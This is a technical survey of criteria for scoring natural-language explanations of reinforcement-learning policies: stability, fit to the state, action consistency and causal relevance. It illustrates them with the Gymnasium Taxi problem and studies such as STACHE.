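# Evaluation criteria for natural-language explanations of black-box decision policies

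## What is being explained, and what is there to score?

A decision policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Robots, game-playing programs and some controllers in mobile-phone networks use policies, and engineers often get them by training a neural network instead of writing the rule by hand. Nobody can tell why such a network chose an action by reading the numbers inside it, so researchers have built explainers, programs that describe a policy's decisions in ordinary sentences. Four kinds of measure help tell good explanations from bad ones: whether the sentence stays the same when the situation barely changes, whether it is true of the situation, whether situations that get the same sentence also get the same action, and whether the thing named in the sentence affects the decision.

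### A taxi on a grid

This section introduces its vocabulary with a small example, the *Taxi* problem from Gymnasium, a software library of standard test problems for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it try actions and collect rewards and penalties. In *Taxi*, a taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue, or R, G, Y and B) and delivers the passenger to another. The taxi has six actions: four moves, a pickup and a drop-off. It loses 1 point for every ordinary step and 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and gains 20 for a delivery.

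The state s is everything the agent observes when it makes a decision. Here it has three features: the taxi's position (25 squares), the passenger's location (4 landmarks or the taxi itself), and the destination (4 options), giving 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Only 404 can occur in play, since an episode normally ends once the passenger reaches the destination. These figures are for version 3 of the problem, Taxi-v3. Gymnasium's *Release Notes* (2026) list a version 4 from April, whose only stated change is a fix to an optional rain setting.

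A policy π gives an action π(s) for each state s or, in some cases, a probability for each action. It is a black box when an investigator can run it on chosen inputs but makes no use of its inner workings. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) sends states to the policy and reads off actions, without using the network's weights. On the taxi grid, 500 queries give the complete table of the policy, so an investigator can compute exactly what they would have to estimate from samples in a larger problem.

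Other explainers use less information. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) builds its explanations from a stored log of states, actions and rewards. A log shows what the policy did, but not what it would have done in a state that never came up. The log alone is therefore not enough for most tests that need a state edit, in which the investigator deliberately changes one or more features of a state and runs the policy again.

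One taxi state from Elashkin and Grumberg's experiments makes a good running example. The taxi stands on R, the top-left corner. The passenger is waiting there too, and wants to go to Y. Elashkin and Grumberg looked at this state with three snapshots of a neural network taken during training. The untrained network drives north, into the wall. The half-trained and the fully trained networks both pick up the passenger. Why do they? Here are three candidate reasons:

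- The passenger is here.
- The taxi is in the corner.
- The destination is Y.

All three statements are true of this state, but some are more specific than others. The passenger is waiting on the taxi's square in 16 of the 500 states, the taxi is in a corner in 80, and the destination is Y in 125. "The passenger is here" depends on whether the taxi's position matches the passenger's location, while the corner statement depends only on the taxi's position and the Y statement only on the destination.

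Anyone who knows the rules will name the passenger as the reason, because a pickup anywhere else loses 10 points. But that reason comes from knowledge of the game, and a network could in principle have learned to attempt pickups in corners, since three of the four landmarks are corners (B is on the bottom edge, one square to the left of the corner). The passenger was also there when the untrained network drove into the wall, so the passenger's presence doesn't show that the network was responding to it. Settling which reason is right requires examining the policy, not just reading the state more carefully.

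### One decision or the whole policy

Each of those reasons concerns a single decision. Elashkin and Grumberg chose that scope because an agent that generally performs well may still make one sudden, catastrophic error, and whoever debugs it needs to know about that move.

Other users want a summary of the whole policy. Terra and colleagues let a user ask when the agent will take a given action, and they answer with a list of conditions drawn from the log. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) has a language model summarise many episodes, covering the agent's recurring strategies, goals and typical failures. Admoni reports that the more abstract and fluent these summaries become, the harder it is to assess whether they match the agent's behaviour.

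What can be scored depends on whether an explanation covers a single decision or the policy's general behavior. For a single decision, an investigator can check whether the explanation is true of that state and how it changes in a neighboring state. A general statement, such as "The taxi picks up whenever it shares a square with the passenger", isn't tied to a particular state. An investigator can still check it against all 500 states, and probably should, but it makes little sense to ask how much it changes from one state to the next. The four criteria apply most naturally to single decisions, and averaging over many decisions gives a score for the explainer as a whole.

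### Where the sentences come from

The oldest of the three usual methods fills in templates. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its control policy and answer general or targeted questions from the people working beside it. They applied the algorithms to hand-written conditional logic and to policies from reinforcement learning, including deep networks. The algorithms use a set of yes/no properties of the state, such as "the taxi is in the corner", each with a ready-made phrase. To explain an action, the program gathers the states in which the policy takes it, finds a compact logical formula that covers them, and joins the matching phrases with "and" and "or".

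Terra and colleagues, who set out to fix this method, list its weaknesses. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of properties. If an action occurs under every combination of properties, the method gives no condition for it. It can also give two different actions the same text, so the reader can't tell which to expect. Their own version groups similar states into clusters and reports the frequent conditions. They kept templates for the wording. When they tried three open-weight language models instead, the models left out some of the information.

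A language model can write the explanation if someone controls its input. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to imitate the policy and give the language model the branch that leads to the action. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the policy, so any mismatch between the two can end up in the explanation.

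In the most recent approach, the language model is an agent with tools. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), it can query the policy directly, for instance on edited states, before giving its final answer.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a large review of ways to score explanations, does not count templated text as a natural-language explanation if it only rewords another explanation. It recommends scoring the underlying explanation instead. This is sensible when the underlying explanation is available, but a user who sees only the reworded version will act on that.

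### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose a policy tries to pick up a passenger in every corner, whether or not one is there. In the example state, a passenger is there and the taxi picks up. A language model that knows how taxis work, and has no other information, will very likely write that the taxi picked up because the passenger was there. This explanation is fluent and gives a sensible reason for a taxi to pick up, but it is wrong about this policy, and the reader will be baffled the first time the taxi tries to pick up in an empty corner.

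Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and later work keeps citing this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by humans, which learns to produce what people find reasonable, though nothing in that training ties its output to the model it is supposed to explain. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and describe a judge who reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

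Kim and colleagues measured how wide the gap can get. They worked with policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game, and scored explanations in 41 scenarios. For faithfulness, an evaluating language model read each explanation and derived five predictions from it, each about what the policy would do after a particular state edit. The researchers then ran the policy and counted the correct ones. This is a form of simulatability, the degree to which someone who has read an explanation can predict the policy's actions. A baseline language model with no verification step scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. A dashboard of standard explanation tools, barely readable at 0.26 for fluency, scored 0.20 for faithfulness. The difference between 0.14 and 0.20 is not much larger than the spread between runs, so it would be rash to call the dashboard better. Still, nearly perfect prose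 bought no faithfulness at all. (The 0.14 is a rate of correct predictions under this procedure. It does not mean that 14% of the statements were true.)

Asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful is not a reliable way to measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in faithfulness scores, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their participant studies, where lay readers struggled to spot facts that the language model had made up.

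Better performance by users is also weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better by treating highlighted punctuation as a sign of a mistake, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's decision process.

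Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful. But nobody can observe the decision process directly to compare it with the text, so researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to conclusions that vary with the task and the model. Its author still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

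### Four relations among states, texts and actions

The explainer turns a state s into a text description D(s), and the policy turns the same state into an action π(s). Each of the four criteria checks one connection among states, descriptions and actions.

Stability runs from state to text: a small change in the state should bring at most a small change in the description.

instability(s) = the largest value, over states s′ close to s, of distance(D(s), D(s′)) ÷ distance(s, s′)

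A low ratio is good. The ratio comes from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which applied it to explanations that assign numerical weights to features. Sentences, unlike weights, can't be subtracted from one another, so anyone who wants this score for text must first choose a distance between texts. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the demand for stability to the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption is weakest near a decision boundary, where a small change in state can switch the policy from one action to another, so a description that changes abruptly there may be accurate.

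Fit compares the text with the state it describes: whatever the description claims about the state should be true of it.

fit(s) = number of claims in D(s) that are true of s ÷ number of claims in D(s) about the state

All three taxi reasons score a perfect 1. The policy π does not appear in the formula, so the score does not test whether the policy acted because of the stated reason. Theoretical work often assumes that an explanation fits the input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines an explanation as a relevant property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph of a savannah, so false explanations hardly arise. They do arise with language models, and Kim and colleagues have their agent check, for example, whether a resource that the draft describes as missing is actually present in the state.

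The policy comes in with action consistency, which runs from text to action. States with the same description should receive the same action.

consistency(s) = probability that π(s′) = π(s), given that D(s′) = D(s)

This is Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, adapted from classifiers to policies. An explainer might write "the taxi is in the corner" both for the example state and for a state in which the taxi is in the bottom-right corner, where there is no landmark. If the policy picks up in one and drives off in the other, the score drops. The other state, s′, is drawn at random from the states that arise in practice, so the same explainer and policy can score well in one setting and badly in another.

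Causal relevance means that if an explanation gives a feature as the reason for a decision, changing that feature should change the decision.

relevance(f, s) = share of edits to feature f after which the policy's action differs from π(s)

Kim and colleagues base their agent's checks on this idea. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older, related method called erasure tests, in which researchers delete the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's decision changes. These tests also assume that the parts of the input contribute independently. The taxi example fits this assumption poorly, because "The passenger is here" depends on two features at once, and an edit to either one makes it false.

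### The same words for different measures

These four criteria come from separate lines of work. No standards body or research community has adopted them as a set, and there is no rival standard. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They found that only 2 of the groups had been used on natural-language explanations in published work, though they think 17 could apply. Few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as good.

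Papers name these criteria inconsistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "robustness" for what Dembinsky and colleagues call "continuity", and Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 paper by Wolf and others that treats much the same idea as a kind of consistency. Terra and colleagues also warn of the reverse, metrics with similar names but significantly different formulas. Two papers' "consistency" scores may therefore measure unrelated quantities.

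| Term | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Dasgupta and colleagues: inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction | Dembinsky and colleagues: repeated runs of the explainer give the same explanation |
| Robustness | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola: the explanation barely changes when the input barely changes | Elashkin and Grumberg: the policy's action stays the same across neighbouring states |
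| Sufficiency | Dasgupta and colleagues: all inputs of which the explanation is true get the same prediction | Jacovi and Goldberg, on erasure tests: how the model responds to the top-ranked features alone |
| Faithfulness | Dasgupta and colleagues: consistency and sufficiency taken together | Kim and colleagues: the share of predictions drawn from the explanation that the policy's actions confirm |

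## Does the explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

A reader who learns why the taxi picked up a passenger bound for Y will expect the same reason when the passenger is bound for G. If the explainer switches from "The passenger is here" to "The taxi is in the corner", the reader can't apply the first explanation to the second case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations to be stable so that readers could reuse them in this way. They argued that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant close to it, and that a simplified account of a model can stand in for the model nearby only if the account is stable there.

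Most of the methods tested did badly. In one case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different map of important pixels.

### Worst case or average

The score is the largest ratio of change in the description to change in the state, measured between the state being explained, s, and each state within a chosen radius ε of it. The score leaves out more distant states because they can reasonably have different explanations. It adapts Lipschitz continuity from calculus, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input.

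When features are continuous, a state has infinitely many neighbours, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimisation routine to search for the worst one, with a budget of 200 evaluations per point (40 for the slower methods). For a dataset of criminal defendants with mostly categorical features, they compared each person only with the other people in the test set. This test is easy to compute but weaker, because it misses bad neighbours outside the sample. They say that no value of the score is ideal in general. The score is mainly useful for comparing explainers under the same set-up.

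Sentences change in jumps, which causes a problem that numerical explanations often avoid. Suppose a template calls a robot "slow" below one metre per second and "fast" above it. Two states on either side of that threshold can be arbitrarily close, while the distance between their descriptions stays the same. The ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input then grows without limit. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) avoid this with a measure called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius of the input, without dividing by the change in input, and random sampling gives a workable estimate of it.

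A worst case can still give a poor picture of ordinary use. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, therefore define the average change in the explanation as well as the maximum, weighting each nearby input by its probability. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, drop the worst case. Their score is 1 ÷ (1 + Δ), where Δ is the expected change in the explanation under small, ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. A score of 1 means the explanation is perfectly stable.

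It is better to report both the average and the maximum deviation between explanations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) reported both for 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, because an acceptable average can hide one very large deviation. They drew 20 slightly altered copies of each input. Twenty draws can easily miss a rare nearby input whose explanation differs greatly, so the sampled maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum.

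### What counts as a small change?

The score also depends on how the investigator measures distance between states. Elashkin and Grumberg use a simple rule for states that mix numbers and categories: add up the differences in the numerical features, then add 1 for every categorical feature that differs. For the taxi this gives

distance(s, s′) = |x − x′| + |y − y′| + (1 if the passenger's location differs) + (1 if the destination differs)

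The example state, with the taxi and passenger both on R and the destination Y, has nine neighbours at distance 1. The taxi can move to two adjacent squares, the passenger can be in four other places, and the destination can be any of three others.

Under this distance, moving the passenger across the whole grid counts as much as moving the taxi one square, and two squares with a wall between them count as adjacent even though the taxi has to drive around it. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the user chooses the features, and that another choice would give different neighbours. Redundant features also change the distance. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a system that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, which shouldn't affect whether temperature is the important factor. Under the rule above, a change of one degree Celsius would count as 2.8 instead of 1, and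 the stability ratio would fall by almost two thirds with no improvement in the explanation.

### How far apart are two sentences?

Take this explanation of the pickup:

- The taxi picks up because the passenger is here.

Now compare it with a paraphrase and with a contradiction:

- The cab collects its rider since both share a square.
- The taxi picks up because the passenger is not here.

The simplest text distance, based on word overlap, is 1 minus the fraction of the distinct words in two sentences that appear in both. The original and the paraphrase share only "the", out of 17 distinct words, so their distance is 16/17, or 0.94. The original and the contradiction share 8 of 9 words, so their distance is 0.11. This measure therefore rates an explainer as much less stable when it rewords its explanation than when it reverses the meaning.

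| Text distance | Paraphrase | Added "not" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.94 | 0.11 | Ignores meaning |
| Embedding distance | Usually small | Often small too | Unrelated texts can come out close |
| Mutual entailment | 0 if judged correctly | 1 if judged correctly | All or nothing |
| Overlap of extracted claims | 0 if extracted correctly | 1 if extracted correctly | Needs a reliable extractor |

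An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Comparing embeddings handles paraphrases better, but the similarity scores can be misleading. In *LExT*, a scoring scheme for explanations of medical answers, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) found that a blank explanation had a similarity of 0.31 to an expert's text about morphine. A string of nonsense about a testbed and an essay had a similarity of 0.88 to an expert's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs. They added a check on medical terms to catch such cases.

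With mutual entailment, a second model judges whether each sentence follows from the other. The distance is 0 if both directions hold and 1 otherwise. Adding one detail to a sentence, such as "and the destination is Y", breaks one direction and makes the distance 1. The second model can also make mistakes because it judges without comparing the two sentences. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recount that models can find the right answer in popular datasets for this task after seeing only one of the two sentences.

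Claim overlap seems the best fit for policies whose states are lists of features. A program turns each sentence of the two explanations into claims such as "taxi and passenger on the same square: yes" and compares the two sets of claims. The investigator can then see which claim changed and reuse the claims to check whether each explanation is true of its state.

### Measure the explainer's own noise first

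A template always produces the same sentence for the same state, but a language model usually doesn't, because it samples its words partly at random. If an investigator changes the state slightly and the model's explanation changes, the cause may be the new state or the random sampling.

The remedy is to measure the noise floor, which is how much the results differ when the explainer runs several times on the unchanged state. If ten descriptions of the pickup state differ from one another by 0.30 on average, and descriptions of neighbouring states differ from them by 0.35, only about 0.05 of that difference comes from the change of state. A worst-case score needs the same number of draws on both sides of the comparison, because the maximum of noisy measurements tends to rise as more are taken. For example, a maximum over nine neighbours should be compared with a maximum over nine reruns.

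The floor has to be measured separately for each model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open-weight models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times, and a text counted as unstable if its label changed even once. LLaMA 3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were the least stable, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave much steadier labels. Explanations written in whole sentences have far more room to vary than these single labels.

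Differences in wording shouldn't count for much if the meaning stays the same. *CAST* (2026), which deals with language models that tag and summarise data, groups tags with the same meaning across runs and scores how far the runs converge on one meaning. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) separately scores the effect of a tiny addition to the prompt and the variation across ten repeated runs.

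Another option is to switch the randomness off, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They ran their language models deterministically so that any change in an explanation would come from the change in the input. But people who use the explainer at its ordinary settings will see more variation than such an experiment measures.

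### Other tests called "stability"

Shailya and colleagues' iterative stability measure comes close to measuring a noise floor, which is how much explanations vary when the prompt stays the same. They prompt a model five times, compute the embedding similarity between each explanation and the expert's, and subtract the variance of the five similarities from 1. A companion measure does the same with three rewordings of the prompt. On two medical datasets, the six models they tested had combined scores between 0.964 and 0.999.

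The formula keeps those scores high even when the explanations vary. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the result can't fall below 0.75. In one of the paper's examples, a model's similarity dropped from 0.87 on the first run to 0.32 on the fifth, where the text had degenerated into gibberish. If the other three runs had matched the first, the score would still have been about 0.95. The formula also treats two explanations as identical if they are equally far from the expert's text, even if they give different reasons.

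Their counterfactual stability is a different test. A larger model rewrites an explanation so that it implies the opposite answer, and the original model answers the question again, given the rewritten text. It gets the top stability score if its answer changes and the bottom score if it doesn't.

The word has yet another meaning in work on reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain why trained agents had failed. They collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where it must land a spacecraft. Each model explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long prompt that included the game's documentation, producing 546 explanations. GPT-5 then graded them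 for correctness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, coherence and how well they followed the prompt.

In this study, an explanation is stable if its grades change little when the prompt changes. Explanations from the short prompts scored higher on all six grades. The gap was largest for conciseness and following the prompt, and small for the other four, which the researchers describe as quite stable. They did not make small changes to a state or measure the distance between two texts. Two explanations could get the same helpfulness grade while giving different causes for the crash, so these results can't replace a Lipschitz score. GPT-5 also graded its own work, which is a problem, though one of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable.

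Suntharamoorthy and colleagues disguised Lunar Lander by removing every mention of the game's name and reversing the representation of the state in the prompt, then collected another 132 explanations. The flights were the same, so a model that worked only from the data should have done about equally well. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, though their other grades held steady or rose. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every grade, including correctness. This fits the suspicion that the first two had relied on prior knowledge of a famous game, though the researchers caution that their disguise may not have hidden it completely. Stability tests should therefore keep the prompt and the feature names fixed while the state changes.

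### How stable is the policy itself?

Even with a good text distance and a known noise floor, a change in the description may reflect a change in the decision, so the policy's own stability has to be measured separately. In STACHE, Elashkin and Grumberg do this by computing a robustness region for a state s, which contains every state that can be reached from s by one-step changes that only pass through states with the same action as s.

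The algorithm is a breadth-first search, which explores the states nearest to the start before moving outward:

1. Put s in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and query the policy.
3. If the action is the same as in s, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action differs, record the state as part of the boundary and don't search beyond it.
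5. Stop when the queue is empty.

The boundary states closest to s are the minimal counterfactuals, the smallest changes that alter the decision. The search always finds them because every earlier state on a shortest path from s to the closest counterfactual is closer to s, so it must have the original action, and the search passes through it. The result is exact because the algorithm queries the policy itself rather than a surrogate. The amount of computation grows with the size of the region, so for large problems the researchers offer a version that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

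They applied it to the taxi at different stages of training and to MiniGrid, a small room in which an agent turns and walks towards a goal.

| State | Policy | Action | States in region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and passenger both on R | Untrained | North, into the wall | 9 |
| Same | Half-trained | Pick up | 3 |
| Same | Fully trained | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi one square from R, passenger at Y | Half-trained | North, away from the passenger | 1 |
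| Same | Fully trained | South | 125 |
| MiniGrid, agent lined up with the goal | Trained | Forward | 16 |
| MiniGrid, agent on a different square | Trained | Forward | 2 |

A small region is not a bad sign in itself. The untrained taxi's region is larger, but its nine states have nothing obvious in common. The three states around the trained pickup differ only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether a pickup is legal. The missing fourth destination is probably R, where the passenger already is. If the taxi or the passenger moves one step away, the trained policies drive instead.

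The navigation state shows the opposite pattern. The half-trained taxi drives the wrong way, and any one-step change alters its decision. After full training it heads south from 125 states, a quarter of the total. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that need precision and grow for general navigation. This broad conclusion makes sense, but it rests on one pickup state and one navigation state.

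The MiniGrid result is probably the most useful for debugging. In the first state, the agent keeps walking forward even if it starts a little to one side. In the second, it also walks forward, and an observer would see nothing wrong, but almost any small change makes it turn.

STACHE outputs sets of states, not sentences, so it has no text to score. Its sets do show how stable a text should be, because each one marks how far an explanation of an action may extend. An explanation of why the trained taxi picks up can stay the same across three states, but must change beyond them because the taxi no longer picks up. An explanation of why it heads south could in principle cover 125 states, but it doesn't have to, because the taxi might go south to fetch one passenger and to deliver another.

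### Stable words about an unstable policy

Suppose an explainer says "The taxi is searching for the passenger" when the half-trained taxi moves north, and repeats this in every state one step away. Its instability is 0, the best possible score, even though the policy takes an action other than north in all ten of those states. The repeated explanation makes an erratic policy sound purposeful, so one that changed between states would have served a user better.

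Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagined an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging it probably wants the explanation to include the noise. But a person who wants to understand the subject of the pictures needs the stable, relevant features, so the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model. Explanations of a policy are mostly used for debugging, so hiding the policy's instability is a fault.

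The usual reply to the objection is to compare s only with neighbours that receive the same action. Bhatt and colleagues build this condition into both their maximum and their average. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write it into the Lipschitz ratio as well. (The 2018 formula doesn't contain it, though the accompanying text speaks of changes too subtle to affect the prediction much.)

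For the trained taxi, counting only neighbours with the same action changes the scores a lot. The robustness region of the pickup state contains that state and two others that differ only in destination, so exactly two of its nine neighbours share its action. Suppose an explainer writes "The passenger is here" whenever the policy picks up and a completely different sentence, at text distance 1, whenever it doesn't. Over all nine neighbours, its worst-case score is 1 and its average is 7/9, or 0.78. Over the two same-action neighbours, both scores are 0. Without the same-action condition, an explainer that follows the policy closely looks almost as unstable as possible. Near a decision boundary, stability and action consistency can provably conflict.

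Requiring that the decision stay the same matters less when most small changes to the input don't affect it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explained text classifiers by removing one word at a time and ranking the words by how much the classifier's confidence fell. They then introduced typos, deletions, reorderings and paraphrases, and counted how often the top-ranked word changed across 64,800 cases. For BERT, an older and smaller language model, it changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of those where the prediction stayed the same. For Llama 70B, the figures were 8.3% and 7.5%. Changed predictions therefore account for very little of the instability.

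It is less clear that the larger model's explanations were better. If removing any one word barely changes the model's confidence, many words tie as most important, and a fixed tie-breaking rule such as "take the leftmost" makes the result look stable. The researchers also worried about overconfident models, but their check removed only the cases where the prediction changed.

Restricting the comparison to neighbours that share the same action can also leave too few states to compare. Around the half-trained taxi's northward move, no neighbour shares the action, so the score is undefined. In the fragile MiniGrid state, only one neighbour remains. Users most need a warning in these states. An investigator should report the size of the robustness region next to the score and should never record an empty comparison as a perfect 0.

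A policy can also choose the same action for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network and found neighbouring inputs with the same prediction but very different internal representations. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the final answer stays the same. One of their measures therefore divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output scores instead of the change in the input. This requires a black box that returns a score for each action, not just the chosen action. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a related measure that penalises explanations that change when the model's behaviour does not.

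Some instability comes from the model and some from the explainer, and in special cases a formula can relate the two. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the Lipschitz ratio for two explanation methods that use random variations of the input. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by twice the spread of those variations. Explanations can therefore be less stable when the model is steeper, while wider variations smooth them out. No such formula exists for explanations written by a language model.

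Even with these refinements, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to give the same explanation for every input, which Yeh and colleagues point out has the lowest possible sensitivity. For example, "The taxi is doing what it learned to do" is perfectly stable across all 500 states and every snapshot of the network, but it is uninformative. They also found that moderately smoothing a numerical explanation, by averaging it with the explanations for nearby inputs, could make it more faithful as well as more stable. There is no obvious way to average sentences, so an explainer that writes text has to become more stable in some other way, and the easiest is to be vaguer.

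## Does the description fit the state, and does it fit the policy?

A vague explanation is both stable and hard to contradict. "The taxi is doing what it learned to do" contains no claims about the state, so the share of its claims that are true is undefined (0 ÷ 0). A useful measure of fit therefore needs both the share of claims that are true and the share of decision-relevant facts that the explanation includes. Without the second measure, an explanation with very few claims can score well.

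### Checking one claim at a time

The procedure comes from Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017). In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, they had neural networks write reports of basketball games from tables averaging 628 records each. To score a report, a second program extracted its claims, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50", and looked each one up in the table. The truth score is the share of claims with a matching record. For coverage, they compared the claims with those in a human-written report of the same game.

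The same steps work for the taxi. The taxi and the passenger are both on R, and the destination is Y. Suppose a language model writes:

- The taxi is on Red and the passenger is waiting there. The passenger wants to go to Blue, so the taxi picks up.

| Claim | Recorded value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi is on R | R | True |
| The passenger is on R | R | True |
| The destination is B | Y | False |

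Two of the three claims are true, which gives a truth score of 0.67. The investigator checks the pickup against the policy's output instead, because it is an action. The word "so" adds a claim about the policy that no recorded value can confirm.

If the model had added that the taxi is in the top-left corner, the score would have risen to 3/4, even though R is the top-left corner and so the reader learns nothing new. To prevent this padding, the investigator should fix the list of possible claims in advance and count each fact once.

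Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts that matter to the decision. Elashkin and Grumberg's robustness region for the trained taxi suggests that the taxi's position and the passenger's location matter to the pickup, and that the destination doesn't. The description mentions both relevant facts, so its coverage is 1 even though it states the destination incorrectly. By contrast, "The taxi picks up because the destination is Y" scores 1 for truth and 0 for coverage.

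Human-written references worked for basketball, but they are a poor source for this list. They would contain what people expect to matter, so the score would tend to measure plausibility. The list has to come from the policy, for instance by editing states and observing how the policy responds.

Programs that extract claims also make mistakes. Wiseman and colleagues' extractor was over 90% accurate on the claims it classified, but it found only about 60% of the claims that the records supported. If the missed claims are false more often than the others, the truth score will be too high. Claims about three taxi features are far easier to extract than claims about a basketball game, and a template needs no extractor because the program already has a record of the claims it printed. For free text, someone should check a sample by hand.

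### Who decides what "near" means?

Suppose the taxi is on the square just east of Y and the passenger is at Y. They are one square apart, but a wall between them makes the drive five moves long. The claim "the taxi is near the passenger" has no truth value until someone chooses a distance measure and a cut-off, because the state records positions, not nearness.

Terra and colleagues describe three ways to set such cut-offs. An expert can choose them, or a program can either use the median of the logged values or fit a small decision tree to find the values at which the policy's actions change most. The median has a drawback if many values lie close to it, because nearly identical states then get opposite words.

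The expert and the fitted tree can disagree about where a threshold lies. In the mobile-network case, where agents tilt antennas, an expert might call signal quality "high" above 13 decibels, while the tree splits at 10 because that separates the data better. At 11 decibels, "signal quality is high" is then false by the expert's definition but true by the tree's.

The choice of cut-off also affects how well the text represents the policy. Terra and colleagues turned their explanations into rules and counted how often the rules chose the policy's action. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the rules matched it 81.8% of the time with fitted cut-offs and 68.3% with medians. But with a fitted cut-off, "high" means "in the range where this policy behaves differently", and an engineer will probably think of 13 decibels. The simplest remedy is to print the number next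 to the word.

Words for place and direction raise the same problem. In *Language is Power*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) described scenes from the shooting game Doom in sentences, which an agent used as its input. They divided the screen into patches, and an object's patch determined the words for its distance and direction. Varying the number of horizontal patches from 3 to 31 had almost no effect on the agent's performance. The designer therefore can't use performance to find the right number of patches and has to choose one.

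### Rules or a language-model judge?

Once the claims and cut-offs are fixed, a program can compare each claim with the state. It gives the same verdict every time and shows which claim failed. But it can check only the claims that someone has defined. If an explanation mentions that the passenger is in a hurry and no rule defines "in a hurry", the program cannot check that claim.

Researchers can use a language model to judge explanations in any wording. Zhang and colleagues, whose explainer turns a branch of a decision tree into prose, used GPT-4o this way. For each decision, they gave it three explanations in random order and a list of true facts, and it ranked the explanations by a single criterion, such as correctness. Rankings take little effort to produce, but they only compare explanations with each other, so the top-ranked one can still be mostly false.

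Some claims, such as "any other move makes the delivery impossible", are about consequences. The state doesn't record consequences, but a program can calculate them if it has an exact model of the environment. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) did this for seven small problems, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a reservoir. They used a model checker, a program that searches every possible course of events, to calculate the exact chance of success from each state and after each action. They then asked language models questions such as which action was best or worst and whether a group of states contained a dead end.

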